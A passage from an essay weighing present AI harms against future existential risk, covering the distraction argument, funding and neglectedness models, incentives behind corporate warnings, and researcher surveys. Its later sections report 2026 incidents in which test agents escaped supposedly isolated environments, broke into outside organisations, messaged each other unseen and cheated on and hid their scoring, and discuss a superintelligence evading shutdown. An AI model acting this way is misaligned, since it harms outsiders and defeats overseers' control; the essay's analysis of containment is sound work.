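Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that the present risks of AI are "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". It is easier to tell whether a remedy works when the harm can be observed. If a hiring program rejects too many women, a regulator can count the rejections, order a change and count again. People who try to prevent a catastrophe rarely get such feedback. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a chapter on donors in this field, points out that donors learn little about which of their strategies work because the events they fear may happen only in the future.

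Forecasts may also be unreliable. According to Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, cited in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field, and accuracy falls quickly as forecasts reach further ahead.

Present harms can be uncertain too. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, though they have been able to study its users for more than a decade. Some AI behaviour that was speculative in 2023 has since happened on a small scale. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's test agents attacked outsiders. This doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, but critics can no longer say that the whole subject is imaginary.

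Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies to the Nature editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. The managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks we should hold a risk to everyone alive to a standard more like that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

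Price concludes that the two sides have different burdens of proof. People who say we should investigate a possible catastrophe need only show that it is not extremely improbable, whereas people who would dismiss it need to be almost certain that it won't happen. He thinks Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain.

One objection is that this would let anyone demand anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities in this case are far from tiny. A survey of machine learning researchers found that the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. These estimates are opinions, though, and may be too high if Tetlock is right.

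Price's asymmetry also assumes that a false alarm does little harm. The editors believe it does a lot, because they think frightening talk encourages an arms race. If they were right, taking the warnings too seriously would be dangerous, as would ignoring them. In any case, a low bar for investigating a risk doesn't determine how much to spend on it.

### Whether the later danger can wait

Putting present harms first is easier to justify if nothing is lost by dealing with future AI later. Some sceptics compare worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the reply that a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Companies are already spending heavily to build more capable systems, and safety methods might take longer to develop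 than the systems themselves. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that waiting until the danger is obvious would mean preparing too late.

Other sceptics expect people to have chances to stop in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building an all-powerful malevolent computer in the first place. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the checkpoints argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have to build it, give it resources and perhaps hand it weapons, and they could refuse at each step.

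Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after a superintelligence has been created are unpromising, because it could hack into systems people had refused to let it use, or copy itself before anyone switched it off. This nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence, and would be less true of a system only somewhat cleverer than its operators. Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. But developers would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before they built it and then agree to hold back, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

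A related argument is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings, such as greed, carelessness and bad regulation. On this view, we should correct those failings anyway, so there is little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. If correct, this would support starting with institutions. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people might have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also warn that the argument could become trivial. If every accident counts as a human failing, it is true that correcting human failings would prevent catastrophe, but this doesn't help us decide what to do.

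### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from articles and interviews by its supporters. In outline:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; technology executives dominate policy discussions and ask to regulate themselves; companies steer public discussion towards future risks; and politicians concentrate on possible future systems when they propose laws.
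2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

For each of the four effects, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Is it happening? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion. | No evidence. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. | Not necessarily. The money could help with both problems. |
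| Executives dominate policy discussions | Partly. Academics, politicians and others also take part. | Probably not. Executives were already powerful. | It could, but the talk also strengthens the case for regulation. |
| Companies steer discussion to future risks | Limited evidence. | Companies seem to use other strategies. | Somewhat, if they played down present harms. |
| Politicians focus on future systems | Recent laws suggest not. | The evidence points the other way. | In principle. |

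On the behaviour of companies, they mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also mention whistleblowers' complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which suggests a wish to keep people quiet about harms of every kind. (Whether companies issue warnings about AI out of self-interest is a separate matter, since a self-interested warning could still be true.)

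They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one problem does not always come at another's expense. Concern about extinction may lead people to look for many ways that AI could go wrong. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data could help with present harms, but under some theories of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent catastrophe. Overall, they find the claim of distraction largely unsupported.

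Their criticism of the causal claims is convincing, but it leaves much untested. Premise 1 combines four effects, and a critic needs only one of them to be real. The evidence about politicians is also dated. A year after Newsom's veto, California enacted SB 53, which focuses on catastrophic risk from the largest developers. Legislators' attention had clearly moved, though this doesn't prove distraction, because the state was also suing Meta over its treatment of children.

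Swoboda and colleagues also rely on an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations in the field were still receiving money. Talk of extinction could still have been a distraction, because interest and funding might have been higher without it. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to estimate what legislators, journalists and donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Readers may want to know that Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, though this is no reason to dismiss the analysis.

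### What five headlines do to a reader

Public opinion is easier to test, because researchers can show alarming headlines to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

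One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be.

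The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase could easily be chance. These ratings would have fallen if worrying more about existential risk made people worry less about immediate harms. In every group in the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

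One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, existential headlines lowered ratings of how significant immediate harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the effects that so many tests would turn up by luck. The corrected P value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and found a small, statistically insignificant rise. The fall in the second was therefore probably a fluke, though it is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

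The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Five headlines in one survey may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. A participant can also rate two dangers at nine out of ten without giving anything up, but a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill this year has to choose. Similarly, a regulator that assigns all six of its AI specialists to hiring software has none left to work on tests for loss of control.

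*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* draws a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Warnings about extinction may not divert much public attention from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, even people who mainly fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

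### Where the money goes

Distraction is more plausible among donors than in public opinion, because donors have limited budgets. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with the money available, had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more to AI safety. Some of that money could have gone to health programmes in poor countries that save a life for about $5,000. He also complained that people worried about extinction had taken over the term "AI safety", so that money for "safety" no longer goes to problems such as the military use of AI.

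The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that funders spent roughly $180 million on AI safety in 2024. About $136 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gave just over twice as much to global health and well-being. Private investment in AI that year was about $150 billion, more than 800 times what the safety field received. The two camps of critics are arguing over very small sums compared with what companies spend to make AI more powerful.

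Coefficient still funds work on present needs. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, the Against Malaria Foundation described a grant in August 2026 as the largest it had received from Coefficient. The grant might have been larger, though, if nobody at Coefficient had worried about AI.

### The next million dollars

The argument from neglectedness accepts that money is limited but concludes that donors should compare how much good the next dollar would do in each field. When few people work on a problem, the most useful projects are often still unfunded, so an extra dollar can do more good there than in a crowded field, where the best projects already have funding. The next dollar may therefore do more good on a problem that is less important overall.

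We can see this in a simple model with diminishing returns. Suppose that

> value of a field's work = weight × ln(spending in millions of dollars)

where the weight expresses how important the problem is and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. Each doubling of spending then adds the same amount of value. The gain from an extra million dollars is approximately the weight divided by current spending.

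In a made-up example, present harms matter five times as much as future AI risk (weights of 5 and 1), and spending is $1 billion on present harms and $100 million on future AI risk.

| | Present harms | Future AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 1 |
| Current spending | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Gain from the next $1 million | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Best split of the same $1,100 million | $917 million | $183 million |
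| Gain from the next $1 million after the best split | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |

In this example, the donor thinks present harms are far more important, yet the next million does twice as much good if it goes to future risk rather than present harms. The best split of all the money still gives present harms five times as much as future risk. Whether present harms come first therefore depends on whether "first" means the larger share or the next dollar. A campaigner who says that present harms deserve most of the money and a donor who sends her next cheque to AI safety could both be right.

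The smaller field loses its advantage as it grows. If spending on present harms stays at $1,000 million, future risk should get all of the next $100 million. After that, the next dollar does equal good in both fields, and donors should split new money between them, with five dollars going to present harms for every dollar to future risk. The conclusion also depends on the weights. If present harms deserved a weight above 10, they should get the next million instead.

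### The figures nobody has

To apply the model to real donations, we would need to know what each field spends, and even that is hard to find out. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's total giving in 2025 at around $1 billion, but could not find a figure for its non-public AI safety grants. It also says that Longview, another funder, directed over $60 million to the field in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million of its $34 million to AI that year, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

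The field may not stay neglected. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, describes a possible "funding shock" and cites an estimate that roughly $370 billion of philanthropic assets could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. If 2 per cent of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would receive $740 million a year, about four times Haimes's estimate for 2024.

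We would also have to decide what belongs in each field, because the two camps can reach opposite answers from the same formula if they define the fields differently. If "present harms" includes world poverty, the field is enormous and AI safety looks neglected beside it. If it includes only harms from today's AI, such as biased hiring software, it may be the smaller of the two, and the argument from neglectedness would then favour the critics of AI safety.

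What additional money would achieve also matters. A field can lack money because nobody knows how to make progress in it, in which case the next dollar may achieve nothing. It could even do harm if it funds safety research that helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. People's time is harder to move between fields than money. For example, a labour lawyer who represents content moderators would probably be of little use in a laboratory that studies the inner workings of language models.

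### How critics answer the sums

Thorstad accepts that donors should think about the next dollar, but he says this is why they need very good evidence before they take it away from programmes that are known to work. At $5,000 a life, a million dollars saves 200 people. To save as many people alive today from extinction, a million dollars of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 40 million. Somebody who thinks the risk is 5 per cent may find such a small reduction easy to believe. But while malaria deaths can be counted, no study could detect this reduction, so donors would have to take it on trust.

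Thorstad (2023) also doubts the large weights that longtermists put on the future. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he argues that their calculations often ignore background risk, the danger that something else destroys humanity later. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the average only to five, because later centuries would be as dangerous as before. One extra century is a great deal, but far less than the millions of years that longtermists often have in mind.

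They can reply that this century is unusually dangerous. If the risk fell to 0.002 per cent a century afterwards, removing this century's 20 per cent risk would add 10,000 centuries to humanity's future on average. Thorstad thinks the hope of such a fall usually depends on a superintelligent AI arriving and protecting humanity from everything else, which he finds implausible. The value of preventing the present danger can therefore change by a factor of 10,000 depending on what one believes about the risk afterwards.

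A donor who maximises expected value will choose a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a wonderful future over saving a million people for certain, if that future is valuable enough. Many people find this absurd. Thorstad says he is unsure where he stands, because theories that avoid this result also have strange consequences.

Thorstad suggests a simpler check, which is to look at where the money goes. Buying malaria nets or giving cash to poor families moves wealth from rich countries to poor ones, whereas paying a research laboratory in California does the opposite. This is a fair point about inequality, but it doesn't show which donation saves more lives. He acknowledges that he has accepted grants from effective altruists and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

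Gebru and her colleagues would probably object to the model whatever numbers were entered, because a donor chooses the weights. The content moderators and gig workers on their list would bear the consequences without a say in that choice, as would everyone whom a badly controlled AI might kill. The objection therefore supports setting priorities more democratically, but it doesn't show which priorities people would choose.

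## What institutional failure implies about future AI risk

Some people who distrust technology companies conclude that warnings about future AI are a sales technique, while others conclude that nobody should rely on these companies to keep a dangerous machine under control. Distrust may therefore be a reason to take future AI risk less seriously when judging how much to believe a warning, but more seriously when considering what would happen if the warning were true.

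### Warnings from people with something to sell

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down and the government to write new rules. Within a day, his rivals Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk had agreed with him. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former US congressman Kinzinger calls this a "convenient sequence of events", though he does not claim that anyone staged it. He also suggests that Altman's earlier predictions of mass job losses conveyed to investors that they must not miss the boom. The investor Michael Burry, quoted in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026), dismisses the recent warnings as "hype and puffery".

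Other critics think the companies want protection from competitors. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats". The article cites an estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, are only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Open-weight models are also cheaper to use, and many are Chinese. Strict rules could drive them out of the market, so von Thun warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls to slow down "very suspicious".

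Neither von Thun nor Loke thinks the companies are pretending. Von Thun says many of the companies' views are "very genuinely held", and Loke believes the companies have both safety concerns and commercial worries.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, is much harsher. Published shortly after Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, it alleges that the outside evaluators Amodei wants would come from organisations financially and personally tied to his company. Some on the left are similarly suspicious. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that two apparently opposed letters from the industry point towards the same future. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* recalls that European and American policy documents used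 to list only proven risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised the industry's voluntary rules.

### How much a warning should change our minds

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is a grave danger. Then the head of an AI company says that it is. She thinks there was a 60 per cent chance he would say this if the danger were real, and a 50 per cent chance even if it were not, because saying so helps his business.

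In 1,000 situations like hers, the danger would be real in 100, and he would give the warning in 60 of those. He would also give it in 450 of the 900 situations where the danger isn't real. The danger would therefore be real in 60 of the 510 cases with a warning, so she should now think it about 12 per cent likely.

| What she learns | Chance of this if the danger is real | Chance of this if it is not | Her belief afterwards |
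|---|---|---|---|
| An executive with something to sell gives a warning | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| The same executive gives no warning | 40% | 50% | 8% |
| A researcher with nothing to gain gives a warning | 60% | 20% | 25% |

The executive's words hardly matter either way. If she later finds out that he would have said the same thing whatever the truth, she should go back to her original 10 per cent, but his bad motives don't give her a reason to go any lower.

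A cynic might say that an executive is less likely to warn people when the danger is real, because companies hide the harm their products do. If we swap the 60 and the 50 to reflect this, a warning lowers her belief to about 8 per cent, but the absence of a warning should raise it to 12 per cent. By the cynic's reasoning, we should therefore worry more when executives play the danger down, as several very powerful ones have. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

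Better evidence has to come from people whose statements depend more on whether the danger is real.

### Alexander's reply to the critics

Scott Alexander, who had earlier replied to Chiang about corporations, tried to supply such evidence in October 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

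Alexander's evidence about the leaders mostly concerns Amodei. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

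This makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fear to raise Anthropic's share price. But he could be sincere about the danger and still be wrong, or still prefer the rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing that he does.

Alexander cites two outsiders, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That isn't quite right about Hinton, who worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. LeCun isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander notes. If people with a financial interest in AI can hold either opinion, we can't infer much from the interest alone.

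Some people have also risked or lost money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation statement, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he wrote that his colleagues' fear "is not a marketing stunt" and that executives express it more openly in private than in the press. Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that the companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, which would be strange if they wanted the publicity.

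These sacrifices are good evidence that people mean what they say, but weaker evidence that the danger is real. The people giving the warnings often know one another and have read the same arguments. In the table, one independent researcher's warning raises belief in the danger from 10 to 25 per cent. A second researcher who reached the same view separately would raise it to 50 per cent, but one who was persuaded by the first would leave it at 25 per cent.

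The companies' warnings about AI have had effects that the companies can't have wanted. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68 per cent supported a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Kinzinger thinks the industry's frightening talk helped to cause the public backlash against data centres. But these effects don't show what the companies intended, because a deliberate marketing plot could also have backfired.

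### What researchers told AI Impacts

Alexander's broadest evidence is an AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of whom he describes as academics with no company affiliation. Katja Grace, whose counterarguments to the case for AI risk were discussed earlier, led it. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026.

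Respondents to the survey estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

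The low response rate would bias the result if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Suppose those who put the chance at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest. Their true share would then be about a third, well below 51 per cent but still large. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for such bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but this check can't reveal the opinions of those who never replied.

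Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The questions differ, but a 56-year gap suggests that the researchers do not have settled forecasts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already criticised how the 2023 round framed its question about extinction.

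A researcher can think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry mainly about other things. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

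The survey therefore shows only that many researchers with no obvious financial reason to exaggerate regard the danger as far from negligible. It can't show that 10 per cent is the right figure, because there are no past machine takeovers from which to calculate a probability. Hinton, who thinks a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

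### How bad institutions can raise the risk

So far, institutional failure has been a reason to discount what companies say. It also affects how well society would cope with a real danger:

> risk = chance that the hazard arises × chance that institutions fail to contain it

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system will arise that is able and inclined to escape human control. If institutions would fail to contain it 20 per cent of the time, the overall risk is 2 per cent, rising to 6 per cent if they would fail 60 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks companies cut corners and governments can't regulate them should therefore be more worried about any given hazard than someone who trusts both.

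This changes the argument about motives. Suppose a trusting person gives the executive's warning modest weight and puts the hazard at 12 per cent. If she thinks institutions would fail 20 per cent of the time, her overall risk is 2.4 per cent. A cynic who ignores the warning keeps his estimate of the hazard at 10 per cent, but he thinks institutions would fail 60 per cent of the time, so his overall risk is 6 per cent. To end up less worried than she is, he would have to put the hazard below 4 per cent, and distrusting the companies doesn't give him a reason to do that.

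However badly AI companies behave, there is no risk of an AI takeover if nobody can build a machine capable of one. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible. If it is possible, he says, it will require many technical innovations, not just bigger language models. He regards the idea that AI will design ever better versions of itself as a story that people have told since the 1960s to avoid discussing the details. He still has a very low opinion of how OpenAI and Anthropic behave, and he wants the government to intervene.

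One of Newport's readers replied that the best models had scored under 2 per cent on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 and had solved it by September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI, but 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. Either score represents fast progress, which makes confident statements about what AI cannot do look risky. However, a high score on a reasoning test does not show that superintelligence is near.

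*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticises the prediction of extinction for depending on three successive steps. AI must start to improve itself explosively, this must produce a superintelligence, and the superintelligence must have goals that are lethal to us. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.1 per cent. Two people who agree completely about corporate greed can therefore still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of more than 100.

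### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to have no access to the open internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that they also took data from another company, Modal Labs. Tom's Hardware says that OpenAI's models also compromised systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments.

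OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, the two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it.

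The researchers running the test did not know any of this was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Other developers then found similar cases. Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* says models from companies including Anthropic and Mistral reached the internet from supposedly secure tests and entered real organisations' systems without permission. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. The UK AI Security Institute's test agents also took unauthorised action against outsiders, as we saw when considering whether good intentions are enough.

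#### What they show about containment

These incidents are mainly evidence about how likely institutions are to fail to contain a hazard. The testers meant to keep the agents away from outsiders but failed, and the developers sometimes learned of the failure days or months later. Since this happened at several companies and a public institute, the cause can't be one badly run firm or the profit motive alone.

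Even a small failure rate also makes a failure likely over many runs. The institute's agents took unauthorised action in about 8 per cent of runs. If every run carries the same independent risk, at least one unauthorised action is more likely than not within nine runs, and companies run far more tests than that.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked them, Information Age reports. They used an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai instead. The incident is a reason to want stricter controls on AI agents, but it also supports von Thun's worry about rules that would leave only a few American suppliers.

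Some institutional responses did work. Hugging Face contained the agents, and the UK institute stopped its own incident quickly once it noticed. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The evidence might justify a higher estimate of how likely institutions are to fail, but it doesn't show that they always do.

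#### What they do not show about extinction

The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. Newport compares OpenAI's test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. In his view, people took a fairly ordinary technology, removed its restrictions and contained it poorly. He expects more "cyber mayhem", but not a catastrophe, if the companies carry on like this.

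Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It still treats their breaking instructions, communicating in secret and covering up their cheating as serious, since software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. This seems right, because a program that deletes a hospital's records does the same harm even if it was only trying to score well on a test.

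The incidents show that developers can accidentally give agents an opportunity to escape and that agents sometimes ignore limits to reach a target, but not that any current system could survive for long once people were trying to stop it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that the risk from present models is low, although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

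We can assess the incidents the same way as the executive's warning. Suppose such break-ins had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if a takeover is a real danger, and a 60 per cent chance if it is not, because careless testing would produce many of them anyway. They would raise belief in the danger from 10 to about 14 per cent. Anyone who thinks the break-ins were much less likely than 60 per cent without a real danger should raise it further.

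### How far "speculative" still fits

Since July 2026, it has no longer been speculative to say that AI agents can get out of a test and attack strangers without their developers noticing.

It still fits predictions about systems that nobody has built. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment opened this discussion, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The incidents make such a loss easier to imagine. But anyone who accepts Christiano's assessment has to assume that the next systems will be much harder to stop than the agents at Hugging Face, and we can only guess how much harder.

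The argument that AI could cause extinction requires still more assumptions. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, accepts that AI's problems are "widespread and multiplying" but says that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

Published figures can hide these differences. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years at 10 per cent if safeguards do not improve. They counted as catastrophic any event that kills over a million people or causes over $100 billion in financial losses. A severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so this estimate and Hinton's 10 per cent describe quite different events.

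Few surveys of researchers date from after the incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. About 30 per cent of respondents thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible. But most saw the greatest risks in how people would use AI. With only 103 respondents, the poll is too small to show whether the incidents changed researchers' minds.

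### Who should have to prove what

Price puts the heavier burden of proof on people who would dismiss a possible catastrophe, because of the harm each kind of mistake would do. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A criminal court tries hard not to convict an innocent person, even though some guilty people go free as a result. An emergency room makes the opposite trade-off with possible heart attacks, examining many healthy people to avoid sending one dying patient home.

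The reasoning behind the emergency room is a simple comparison. A precaution is worth taking if

> reduction in the chance of harm > cost of the precaution ÷ size of the harm

If a test costs $1,000 and a missed heart attack counts as $1 million of harm, the test is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a missed heart attack by more than 1 in 1,000. Suppose that independent monitoring of every large AI test would cost $10 billion. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the monitoring is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 800,000. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that Newport is right could still support the monitoring. But, as Thorstad said about donations, nobody could measure so small a reduction, so we would have to judge whether the monitoring was likely to work at all.

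Price also says that people with interests at stake will often attack those who give warnings, and that a good procedure filters out these attacks unless they bear on how credible the advice is. A company's interest in regulation does bear on that, so critics are entitled to raise it. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invited such suspicion herself in an interview that SMARTmania describes, because a laboratory pays her. Even after discounting warnings from people with such interests, we still have to listen to warnings from people without them.

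The low burden of proof doesn't apply to every remedy a worried executive proposes. A rule that left three companies in charge of the most powerful technology in the world could do lasting harm, which should be counted as part of the rule's cost. If that harm came to $10 trillion, the rule would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 800 to be worthwhile. This is the strongest form of Von Thun's objection. He does not deny the danger, and he prefers the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general models to test them and report serious incidents.

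Price finds that NASA was better placed before the Challenger disaster than society is with AI in one respect, since an institution existed and everyone knew whose job it was to decide. That institution still failed. The engineers' managers at first agreed with them and formally recommended a delay, then gave way when NASA officials objected. Price, writing in 2024, thought no institution had the equivalent job for AI. Governments have since given part of it to some regulators and testing bodies, though in July 2026 one of those bodies had to contain its own agents.

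## How present and future risks are connected

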